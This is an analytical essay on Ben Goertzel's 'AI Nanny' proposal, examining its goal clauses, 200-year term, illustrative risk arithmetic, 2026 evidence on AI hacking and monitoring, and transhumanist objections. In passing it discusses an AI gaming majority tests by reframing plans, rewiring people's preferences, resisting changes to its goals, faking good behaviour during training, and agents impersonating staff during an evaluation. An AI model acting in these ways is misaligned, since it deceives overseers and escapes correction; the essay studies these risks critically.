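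A nanny might exploit these loopholes without any wish to deceive. Its action selection system looks for the actions that best achieve its goals, so if a plan fails the majority test in one form and passes in another, the system will choose the form that passes. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention an extreme case, in which a machine built to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences changes their brains to make them want things that are easy to provide. One repair would be to judge whole plans instead of single actions, using descriptions written by people with no stake in the result. But the nanny would still know far more about its plans than those people would.

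Goertzel included the mandate to be open-minded because he knew that nobody could specify the goals perfectly. He called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and admitted that the nanny might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded along with everything else. He thought it was important to learn how the nanny behaved before giving it too much power.

The mandate is also limited to whether the nanny is misinterpreting its goals. If the nanny has correctly understood a bad goal, even the most thoughtful person can only try to present a change to that goal as a matter of interpretation.

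In his reply to Althaus, jimrandomh objected to the clause on similar grounds, calling it "a destabilizing factor and a security hole". He argued that it is very hard to make a system that accepts corrections towards a better interpretation but not towards a worse one. Someone who wanted to take over the nanny could try to persuade it that its builders had meant something else, instead of breaking into its code. He thought the clause might work if the nanny took suggestions only from a trustworthy group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided that they kept their sanity and their values as they grew extremely old. This would make the nanny harder to fool, but it would give the group great influence over the world, and someone would have to choose its members.

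Another commenter, Will Newsome, offered a hypothesis about why the two sides reacted so differently to language like this. People on LessWrong, he suggested, tended to think of every AGI as essentially a computer program, while people who thought like Goertzel saw at least some AGIs as partly like persons. Open-mindedness is a familiar virtue in people, and most sensible adults can listen to criticism without falling for every trick. For a program to be open-minded, somebody has to write a procedure for accepting input that changes how it behaves.

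### The 200-year term

Goertzel called 200 years a somewhat arbitrary number that he used for convenience, and he did not estimate how long the research would take. When asked what would happen after that time, he said he had no idea and that this was the whole point, because people would have a much better idea of what was possible after two centuries of research under the nanny's protection. He wanted everyone to be able to choose between merging with powerful AI minds and remaining an ordinary human.

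For this to happen, somebody has to develop the AI that takes over. In his reply to Althaus, jimrandomh could not see how the nanny could allow this while carrying out its duty to block threatening technologies. An AI more intelligent than the nanny would count as a threat, and nobody could get it ready without doing research and building prototypes. A nanny that enforced the ban strictly would reach the end of its term with no AI to hand over to.

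Carl Shulman suggested in the same thread that the nanny would probably block only "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement". This removes the plain contradiction, because approved scientists could then work on a successor under supervision, but it leaves open who would approve them. It also works only up to a point, because the nanny can supervise people by being much smarter than they are, and the successor must eventually become smarter than the nanny. From then on the nanny would be in the position of the chimps in Goertzel's comparison, and it would have to rely on whatever the researchers had established while the successor was still weaker.

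The handover mandate requires the new AI to be more intelligent, but does not require it to be friendly. Taken literally, it would oblige a nanny in its last year to hand control of the world to a dangerous machine if no better one existed. A strong majority would presumably oppose this, so the mandate would conflict with the majority clause. Without a ranking of the goals, nobody can tell which one the nanny would follow.

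If 200 years passed without a solution, Goertzel wrote, one obvious answer was to launch the nanny again for another couple of hundred years. Another was to relaunch it with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control, if the nanny or humans had thought of one by then. But the goals he lists do not provide for a relaunch. The nanny would have a strong inhibition against changing its own deadline. People could change it only after they got control back, and the world would have no nanny in the meantime. The one way to extend the term that fits the wording is for people to build a second nanny, slightly more intelligent than the first, and for the first to hand over control to it. They could repeat this every 200 years and put off the singularity indefinitely.

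Richard Kennaway thought something like this was likely. In a comment on Althaus's post, he called temporary emergency measures a standard trap in politics, because the right time to repeal them tends never to arrive. His example was Britain's income tax. Sir Robert Peel, who had opposed an income tax before the 1841 election, introduced the present one as a temporary measure in 1842. It expires every year, and the government renews it each time.

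The comparison applies best to a relaunch, when people would again be choosing between a familiar protection and an uncertain freedom. After 200 years without disease or poverty, many of them might see no reason to take the risk. The comparison applies less well to the original term, because Parliament can renew a tax whenever it likes, while Goertzel's nanny would have a built-in deadline and an inhibition against changing it. If the machine worked as designed, it would be more likely than any government to give up power on time.

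The same inhibition is dangerous if the design is wrong. Goertzel lists the objection that somebody might see a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and his entire answer is "Oops." He had little to offer because the nanny would resist changes to its goals, block any technology that could disable it, and be open-minded only about whether it had misinterpreted its goals.

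Goertzel and jimrandomh each suggested some form of trial period with limited powers. Such a trial would catch some flaws but might miss the worst ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI with the wrong goals could pretend to behave well while people were still teaching it, and a nanny with little power would have fewer chances to show what it would do with a lot of power.

### The 2012 paper

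The abstract of the academic version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, doesn't specify a number of years. The nanny might delay the singularity until people better understood how to bring one about well, or it might delay it forever.

In his response to the paper, Chalmers describes a nanny of the first kind, which would monitor and prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people better understood the processes and the risks. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, an encyclopaedia-style entry that cites both of Goertzel's texts, says that a nanny could stop at a set time, stop once a set of conditions is met, or never stop.

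If the nanny gave up power when people understood enough, instead of on a fixed date, that would solve the problem of the dangerous successor in year 200. It would also strengthen Kennaway's objection, because people can always argue that they do not yet understand enough, while everyone can agree that 200 years have passed. The nanny or some group of humans would have to judge when the condition was met, and whoever decided might also be the one who would lose power.

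A permanent nanny would be easier to specify because it would need no mandate to hand over control, so blocking AI research would no longer conflict with preparing a successor. But it would abandon the purpose Goertzel stated in the essay, which was protection "not forever, but just for a while". The abstract presents both versions as things humanity might choose to build, and does not recommend the permanent one.

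The GreaterWrong entry also changes the majority clause. It describes the nanny as reluctant to act against "humanity's extrapolated desires", which recalls Yudkowsky's proposal to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel's nanny would only have to predict how people as they are would react to news of a particular action. This is a simpler question, but it makes the framing of that news matter more, since people who knew more and thought faster would presumably be harder to mislead.

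### A successor in year 20

Suppose that, 20 years after the launch, a laboratory finds a promising design for a self-improving AI that would stay friendly to humans. Its scientists have tested small versions and want to build the full-scale one.

The nanny would probably already know about the project. Under its current goals, it would have to stop the project, because an AI more intelligent than the nanny could prevent the nanny from achieving its other goals. With Shulman's proposed change, the nanny could let an approved laboratory continue under supervision. But it could not make itself much smarter to check the design, so it would have to judge a mind that would become more intelligent than its own.

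The nanny's mandate is to hand over "within" 200 years. Goertzel accepts that if scientists had a design ready in year 20, people would have to wait another 180 years, and he tells them that patience is a virtue, though the wording seems to permit a handover as soon as the design is ready. The scientists would have to put their design away, and the nanny would have to guard it until the deadline against anyone who wanted to use it early.

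Whether the wait is worthwhile depends partly on how well the nanny has done its other work. If a million people a year still die against their will, and the successor would end this at once, waiting 180 years would mean 180 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, launching a successor with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would cause 80 million deaths on average, so the nanny would save more people by handing over now. If the chance were 5 per cent, the average would be 400 million deaths, and it would be better to wait. The two death tolls are equal when the risk is 2.25 per cent. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make extinction a much greater loss.

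On the same figures, a fixed date seems a poor rule. Ten more years of testing would mean 10 million deaths, which is justified if the tests lower the risk by more than an eighth of a percentage point. The nanny could therefore justify waiting as long as each decade of research made the successor that much safer, and should hand over when it no longer did. Goertzel avoids this calculation by assuming that nobody will be dying.

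The majority clause might not settle the matter either. If half the world wanted the successor and half feared it, no strong majority would oppose launching it or locking it away. Even if opinion leaned one way, the nanny could influence it by announcing the successor as "a cure for death" or as "a machine that nobody can switch off".

The scientists could also tell the nanny that it was misinterpreting its goals, because its builders had wanted it to protect people until a friendly successor arrived, and one had now arrived. They would have a good case, and Goertzel's nanny would have to listen with an open mind, but a group with a dangerous AI and a plan to take over the world would make the same argument.

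## The argument for building one

In the 2011 essay, Goertzel condensed his case for trying to build a nanny into five premises:

1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology, even if someone wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent the disasters it makes possible.
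4. A nanny is significantly easier to create than an AI, or any other technology, that would very probably launch a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long-term limit on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel called the first four premises empirical and the last normative, because it concerns what people should want. He considered each of the first four likely but not certain, and concluded that trying to build a nanny was "probably a good idea".

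The argument is that if technology keeps advancing and makes mass destruction easy, and people cannot watch everyone who might use it that way, the world needs stronger protection. A friendly superintelligence could provide it. According to LessWrong's entry *Nanny AI*, Goertzel thought a nanny would be much easier to build, but Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this.

Goertzel needs the premise about long-term limits to explain why the nanny should ever step down, since a working nanny could impose a long-term halt even if nobody can do so now. Anyone who rejects the premise has a reason to prefer the "eternal" version in the abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*.

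### Comparing the risks

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because none of them concerns how dangerous the nanny would be. A machine that is easier to build than a Friendly AI might still be more likely to ruin the world than the terrorists and rival AIs it would guard against. Goertzel wrote that the nanny would carry risks and that the question was whether it was "better than the alternatives", but he didn't estimate how risky either would be.

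Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose humanity has a 0.4 probability of failure if it goes ahead without a nanny, with failure meaning extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future. Its probability of success is then 0.6. Suppose also that a nanny has a 0.2 probability of failing in one of these ways during its term, and that if it gets through its term, the handover fails with probability 0.1. Both stages have to succeed, so the probability of success with a nanny is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is higher than 0.6, and on these numbers people should build one.

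More generally, if *u* is the probability of failure without a guard, *n* the probability that the nanny fails and *h* the probability that the handover fails, a nanny is the better choice when

(1 − *n*)(1 − *h*) > 1 − *u*.

With *u* at 0.4 and *h* at 0.1, the nanny loses its advantage once *n* passes one third. Spread evenly over the nanny's 200-year term, a one-third chance of failure is about 0.2 per cent a year, so even a nanny that was 99.8 per cent safe in any given year would be no better than having no nanny.

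The result also depends on how much people learn during the delay. Suppose the unguarded risk of 0.4 combines a 0.1 probability that someone destroys civilisation before superintelligence arrives with a one-in-three chance that the superintelligence, if it arrives, turns out badly. The probability of success without a nanny is still 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The nanny removes the danger of early destruction. But if two centuries of research produce nothing useful, the handover will also go badly one time in three, and the probability of success with a nanny will be 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53. In this example, protection alone doesn't make up for the nanny's own risk, so the plan is worthwhile only if the research makes superintelligence safer.

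Goertzel's conclusion is about *trying* to build a nanny, and the attempt might not succeed in time. Humanity would then have no nanny and might be worse off than before, because the project's research could have helped other people build AGI without the safeguards. If a failed attempt lowered the probability of success from 0.60 to 0.55, trying would be worthwhile only if the project had at least a 29 per cent chance of finishing first.

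"Failure" also covers very different outcomes. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "catastrophic" for a risk that could kill ten million people or more. Civilisation could recover from many disasters of that size, but it might never recover from a nanny that kept everyone healthy and never gave up control. People who accept the same probabilities can therefore still disagree about the nanny, because they disagree about how bad these outcomes are.

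The comparison also changes if people can reduce the danger in other ways. If ordinary laws and defences could lower the risk without a nanny from 0.4 to 0.25, going ahead without one would succeed with probability 0.75 and would be the better choice. Evidence about halting technology, how hard it is to cause destruction, and human monitoring helps in judging how large that risk is and whether people could reduce it themselves.

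### Halting the technology

AI has advanced at the kind of exponential rate Goertzel expected. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports measurements by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent each quarter, or 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

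Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. The decline also slows, from 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32 per cent two years later. Other estimates differ widely, though even the lowest is a very rapid fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found yearly reductions of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, and an Epoch AI analysis that found a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are subsidising AI companies' losses, so prices may be falling faster than the underlying costs.

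But a fast trend is not necessarily unstoppable. Prices fall partly because companies compete, and governments could in principle restrict that competition, so Goertzel's premise depends more on whether they would want to. Sotala and Yampolskiy give an economic reason to doubt that they would. Employers gain whenever a machine does a job as well as a person for less than the person's salary. As machines take over routine work, the remaining jobs require more adaptability, which makes an AGI even more valuable. Armed forces have similar incentives. In 2000 the US Congress told the military to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010.

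Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, reached a similar conclusion, although he argued that people should not build human-level machines until they can show the machines are stable and obedient. He would have welcomed an indefinite postponement, but he thought arms races and humanity's record gave little reason to expect one.

Events in 2026 provide evidence on both sides. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that three days later the US government banned non-citizens from using it because of concerns about its hacking abilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. A government had taken a leading AI system out of public use in less than a week, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can control the technology.

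However, the ban applied to the use of a finished model, and the government lifted it after Anthropic addressed the method of bypassing the model's safeguards that had prompted the ban. Development continued, and later that year OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

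Goertzel's premise holds if it means that nobody has stopped the field as a whole, but governments can still interrupt or delay particular systems. Several well-timed delays might reduce the unguarded risk enough to make a nanny unnecessary.

### The falling cost of destruction

To illustrate the danger, Goertzel asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists, and to consider what they could do now and in twenty years.

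Fifteen years later, the clearest evidence that such a group could do more with fewer resources comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute tests what AI models can do in "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company for the first time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network without human help in all 12 attempts.

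*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest cost about $50. The median run of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, cost $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the price of this ability also fell 13-fold in a year, the $168 attack would cost about $13. That is only an illustration, because Roodman and Bye did not measure the price of hacking.

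The test was easier in some ways than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders may matter, because in an earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 per cent of the tests of evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

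Something closer to a live trial came in October 2026, when the PHP Foundation released emergency patches for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) groups them with other AI-discovered flaws and asks whether the security industry overreacted. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, and began trying on a mass scale soon after them.

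Few of those attempts seem to have worked. The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. But SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, still distinguished these successes from the widespread damage many had feared.

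The episode gives Goertzel's premise mixed support. A great many people could try to attack, as he would have predicted, but defenders released a fix and avoided a mass disaster. The most serious known breach also came from hackers with apparent links to a major power, who are a poor match for his disaffected young scientists.

Longer-term figures are mixed as well. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out some of the attack in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The database counts published reports, so part of the increase may come from investigators and journalists paying more attention. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber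 incident. But a poll of individuals would miss many attacks on companies and governments, and three months is a short period.

Defenders use the same technology. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, around 3.5 times the highest monthly number before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Fixing a flaw stops attackers from using it, but only where people install the fix, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

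AI companies also try to stop people from using their models for attacks. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But the company may notice the attempts and block the account, which is why OpenAI combines refusals with monitoring.

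Neither measure works well once people can run an equally capable model on their own computers. In a review of its research from 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. It based this on general tests, so the gap in hacking ability may differ. But if it's similar, safeguards at the leading companies give defenders roughly a year to prepare.

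Computer attacks rarely kill people in large numbers, so the case for a nanny depends heavily on whether biological weapons are becoming easier to make. The record of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is somewhat reassuring. Like the group Goertzel imagined, it had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have.

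AI could supply some of the expertise that such a group lacks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The safeguards were a precaution, and the company had not shown that the model could help that much.

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as knowledge. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will probably have advanced less by 2030 than the digital parts, although people will have strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks. The forecast concerns legitimate research, but anyone making a weapon would face many of the same difficulties. The evidence that destruction is getting easier is therefore much stronger for computer attacks than for the biological ones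 that could kill millions.

### What people can monitor

Goertzel's premise about monitoring covers both the people who build advanced technology and those who use it, but one group is harder to watch than the other.

The largest AI projects are fairly conspicuous because they need data centres that consume enormous amounts of electricity. Outside researchers can also estimate how much computing power a site contains. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a private research group can estimate the capacity of a Chinese site, governments with satellites and intelligence services can presumably do better. As long as the most capable models need sites of this size, people can track who can build them.

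Chips are harder to follow than buildings. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Researchers could detect the trade in public statistics, which counts against Goertzel's premise. But they found it only after the chips had moved, and his premise is about preventing dangerous events as well as noticing them.

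Once a model exists, tracking what people do with it is much harder. Stewart reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could soon be running if they used cheap models. Even a hundredth of that upper bound would be far too many for human inspectors to follow one by one. Models that run on home computers don't need a company's servers, so no company can monitor their use.

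Human judgement is also becoming less useful for some kinds of monitoring. According to Epoch AI, Americans could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In October 2026, during another company's evaluation of AI behaviour, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not reach any private data.

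Goertzel was therefore largely right that people would struggle to monitor advanced technology, or at least its use, without help. But this doesn't show that they need a nanny. Companies already use automated systems to watch for misuse while people set the rules and decide what to do about violations. OpenAI, for example, says it has expanded its monitoring of high-risk users. Tools like these might fail, and nobody yet has one that covers the whole world. The argument for putting a machine in charge also requires that human institutions would respond too slowly even with good information. Goertzel believed this, but it's a claim about governments that his premise about monitoring doesn't establish.

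### The case against permanent limits

No measurement can prove or refute Goertzel's premise that very long-term limits on technology are undesirable. He based it on what humanity would lose. He hoped technology would end disease, scarcity and death, and also enhance human minds, create new forms of life and carry intelligence throughout the universe. An AI nanny could provide the basic comforts on this list while holding back most of the rest.

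Surveys can show whether other people share his view. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, surveyed American adults about AI that matches experts or surpasses humans. Majorities considered its benefits good reasons to develop it and its risks good reasons not to. People who knew more about AI were more likely to see the risks as good reasons to hold back. These answers fit a delay at least as well as they fit a permanent ban or an unrestricted race, but the survey concerned AI, not technology in general.

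Many people who want to stop AI development also want only a temporary halt. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American, calls for a halt until people have properly discussed safety. Goertzel could accept the aim of such a halt and still doubt that anyone would obey it.

Goertzel's own plan fits awkwardly with the premise, because two hundred years is a very long limit by most standards. A delay of that length ending when he published the essay would have begun in 1811, before the first public steam railway, and nobody alive at the start would have lived to see it end. He can call his delay temporary partly because he expects the nanny to abolish involuntary death, so the people who accept the limit will still be alive when it ends. If the nanny failed to do so, several generations would live and die under a restriction they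 had not chosen.

The choice between a temporary and a permanent nanny depends heavily on the value of a singularity. A permanent nanny would avoid the risk of a handover, so, using the earlier illustrative numbers, its probability of success over the first 200 years would be 0.8 instead of 0.72. If life under the nanny were worth 90 per cent as much as life after a good singularity, the two plans would be equally good, because 0.8 × 0.9 is also 0.72. Someone who valued a quiet, comfortable human world more highly than that would prefer the permanent nanny. Goertzel, who wanted some of his copies to ascend to "godhood", would put the figure much lower.

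A permanent nanny would also have unlimited time to fail, which is a reason to reject it even for people who have no hopes for the singularity. If it had a 0.2 probability of failing in every 200 years, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting a thousand years without failing. But the risk might be concentrated in the first few years, when design flaws would be most likely to appear. In that case, a nanny that had survived its first century would be much safer to keep.

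## Transhumanist objections and Goertzel's defence

Many of those who replied to Goertzel in 2011 were transhumanists who wanted much the same future as he did. Most of their replies are reader comments on the copy of his essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. The comments are short and uneven, but several raise problems that his five premises don't address.

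### Freedom

Goertzel himself wrote that a large part of his personality rebelled against the nanny, because he hated bosses, bureaucracies and anything else that restricted his freedom. One commenter on his essay argued that the freedom to pursue happiness is what matters, and that it requires informed consent. The nanny would not ask for consent, and its majority clause would not protect minorities.

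The restriction would be especially hard on transhumanists. *Anarchy and Transhumanism* sets out the principle that people should expand their physical freedom just as they seek to expand their social freedom. Physical freedom here includes "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter one's own body. But a person who became more intelligent than the nanny would threaten it as much as a rival machine would, so the nanny would have to limit how far people could improve their own brains.

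Goertzel could answer that a good nanny would rarely interfere with anyone, since few people try to build weapons or superintelligent machines. If freedom means that nobody interferes, most people would be about as free as they are now. But the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. By that definition, the nanny would make everyone less free because nobody could stop it from interfering.

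The anarchist William Gillis, in a 2015 speech that the IEET published, accepted that greater freedom had brought greater destructive capacity, and imagined a hobbyist in a Seattle garage making an apocalyptic virus. This is close to Goertzel's premise that destruction is becoming easier. Anyone who accepts that premise but rejects the AI Nanny needs another way to prevent such attacks.

### Patriarchs and elites

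One IEET commenter, who linked to a longer critique of the proposal, wrote that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression". This objection applies even if nobody builds a nanny, because people who come to believe that they are too immature to govern themselves may accept more control from existing states and companies. Goertzel compares humanity to children with a nanny and to chimps under supervision, and powerful people have long used similar comparisons. In 1919, the Covenant of the League of Nations put the peoples of former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations" because they supposedly could not yet stand alone.

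Existing institutions would run the nanny's surveillance systems and robots until its launch. If the nanny proved impossible to build, people would be under surveillance without the promised protection.

Goertzel's partial answer is that the nanny would abolish scarcity, removing one of the main ways some people control others. Its fixed term is also better than the League's arrangement, which set no date for independence. South Africa kept control of one of the territories under that arrangement, now Namibia, until 1990. But Goertzel does not say who would own land and companies under the nanny. If it fed and housed everyone but otherwise left property alone, it could preserve much of today's inequality of power for 200 years.

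Another commenter expected a privileged few to develop AI for their own purposes, and thought that even a world government would not make military and intelligence agencies open and democratic. Goertzel considered the risk that the builders would hide an override in the nanny, and suggested an open, international, democratic development process to reduce it. But an elite wouldn't need a hidden override if it could influence the official goals. If the builders defined a "strong majority" as 90 per cent of humanity, a group of slightly more than a tenth of the population could protect any action that favoured it, by not opposing it.

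One reader pointed out that Goertzel's own OpenCog project was open source, and asked how any central institution could keep control of such a system. If everyone can inspect the nanny's design, outsiders can check it for unfair goals, but rivals can also copy it without its goals.

### Inhibited minds

The commenter who called a mind with fixed goals an oxymoron suggested instead creating an intelligent being without specific rules and asking it to help "if it feels like helping us". The best argument for this is that wise people revise their aims as they learn, and a guardian that couldn't might spend two centuries enforcing its makers' mistakes. But an AI with no goals would have no wish to help, so its builders would still have to give it some. Goertzel warned against anthropomorphising AI and saw no reason why a machine designed to pursue certain goals would tire of them.

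In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), James Hughes, a sociologist and the IEET's executive director, had already raised an ethical difficulty with limiting an artificial mind's intelligence. He recommended an essay by Nick Bostrom on creating artificial minds ethically. As Hughes explained it, people who create such a mind should want it to flourish, and should not build one that can reach an IQ of 120 but never go further. The nanny's inhibition against rapidly becoming more intelligent looks like a limit of this kind. If the nanny were conscious, humanity would be confining the mind that protected it in order to gain 200 years of safety. Hughes did not think minds should grow without limit, though, and doubted that an IQ of 120 million would be acceptable.

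He also used a cartoon to show how a promise can fail. A robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" that it will not kill anyone, then goes off to edit the entry. Later, jimrandomh feared this kind of drift in the nanny's goals.

### More time or less

Some readers welcomed Goertzel's idea as a way to gain time. One complained that transhumanists had spent years on grand schemes while ageing, heart disease and cancer "outflanked" them. This commenter expected Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition to take a hundred years, by which time everyone in the discussion would be dead. The commenter therefore thought the nanny was a reasonable "Plan B".

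This reader wanted to live longer, whereas Goertzel wanted more time for research. A delay alone would harm people who hoped the singularity would save them from ageing, because more of them would die before it came. They would benefit only if the nanny itself ended ageing fairly soon, so their support depends on its mandate to abolish disease and involuntary death.

A commenter who identified as a "technoprogressive" preferred something like a prosthesis for human judgement, which would warn people when they were being careless. The commenter cited as a precedent Stafford Beer's attempt in the 1970s to build such a system in Chile. A system that only advised people would leave decisions to them, which would avoid much of the objection that an AI Nanny restricts freedom. It might help a careless laboratory, but terrorists could ignore its warnings.

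At the other extreme, one reader was "counting on" AI nannies but expected them to speed up the singularity. Goertzel had written that the nanny would limit change to what the transhumanist Max More called a "Surge", and this reader thought a restrained surge would be futile. The reader believed that friendliness increases with intelligence above the human level, and that superintelligent beings free from scarcity would have no need to get rid of people. The reader saw the period before they arrived as the real danger and wanted it to be as short as possible.

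If both beliefs were true, delay would be a mistake. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent each year, civilisation would have only about a 13 per cent chance of surviving 200 years without better protection. But a machine may have no reason to spare people even if it doesn't need to harm them. Goertzel had already worried in 2004 that an AI might find a better use for the matter in human bodies.

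### The government analogy

The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, remarked that the nanny seemed less friendly than Friendly AI and wished Goertzel good luck selling it. He had expected this kind of reaction. When people called the nanny odious, Goertzel agreed, but answered that government is odious too and apparently necessary.

Goertzel suspected that without governments, gangs of armed thugs would impose even less pleasant forms of control. He argued that Stone Age people could manage without government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies. Later technologies made government necessary and gave it the means to operate. He thought new technology was likewise creating the need for an AI nanny and would provide the means to build it. He challenged his critics to suggest a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic.

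The analogy is a good answer to anyone who rejects the nanny only because it would use force. Most people accept that some coercion can prevent worse coercion, and a national government cannot do much about a virus made on another continent. But the nanny would lack several things that make governments tolerable.

People can replace a government through elections or revolt, and even secure dictators eventually die, but the nanny would not age and would block technologies that could disable it. Governments also compete. More than two and a half million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, making it clear which system people preferred. Under a worldwide nanny, nobody could leave, and there would be no other system to compare it with.

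Rulers also depend on the people they rule. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds in Moscow. The nanny would not need soldiers to cooperate, because it would have robots that could attack crowds and factories to make more of them.

Goertzel answered part of this by saying that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and he saw no reason why the nanny would become greedy or selfish. A ruler without selfish interests might need fewer checks. But elections, courts and foreign examples also expose honest mistakes, which the nanny could still make. The defence also assumes that the nanny would work as designed. A commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* thought that Anissimov, a fellow transhumanist, was right to challenge Goertzel's certainty that he could design a nanny that worked as intended.

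Goertzel's appeal to history also supports his case less than it appears to. The science fiction writer David Brin, in *Anticipating Artificial Intelligence*, argues that rules did little to restrain the powerful until former serfs and subjects gained practical tools for holding them to account. If Brin is right, government became tolerable only once people could check it. The nanny's majority clause is a rule that people would have no such tool to enforce. A program may follow its rules more reliably than a king does, but only if the programmers wrote the rule they intended.

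Goertzel quoted Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others that people have tried. Nobody has tried an AI Nanny, and it would be more like those other forms of government than like democracy, because people could not vote it out.

Designers could restore some of these checks. In a 2024 episode of the Mindplex podcast, Brin suggested that for another 20 to 30 years people keep control of the electricity, chips and computing time that AIs need. Goertzel, who co-hosted the episode, answered that "there's no unified us", because different groups of people are trying to kill each other. These conflicts would be a serious problem for a nanny with an off switch, since a group that seized the switch could threaten to leave the world unprotected. But they are also a reason to doubt that the groups would agree on what the nanny should do.

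### The global brain, abundance and transparency

Several commenters took up Goertzel's challenge and suggested alternatives. The most popular was the global brain, a networked mind of people and machines that Goertzel himself had proposed in 2004 as a possible steward. Its most enthusiastic advocate wanted to draw continuously on the ethics and wisdom of everyone online, and believed the collective would correct its own mistakes. At its best, the plan would let everyone take part in governing and would not depend on one set of programmed goals.

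Large groups can correct mistakes when their members judge independently. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time if they judge independently, but only 60 per cent of the time if they all copy the same source. People online copy each other constantly. The comments in favour of the global brain quote the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's warning that an online crowd can turn into a mob, and reply that a large enough collective would cancel out its mobs.

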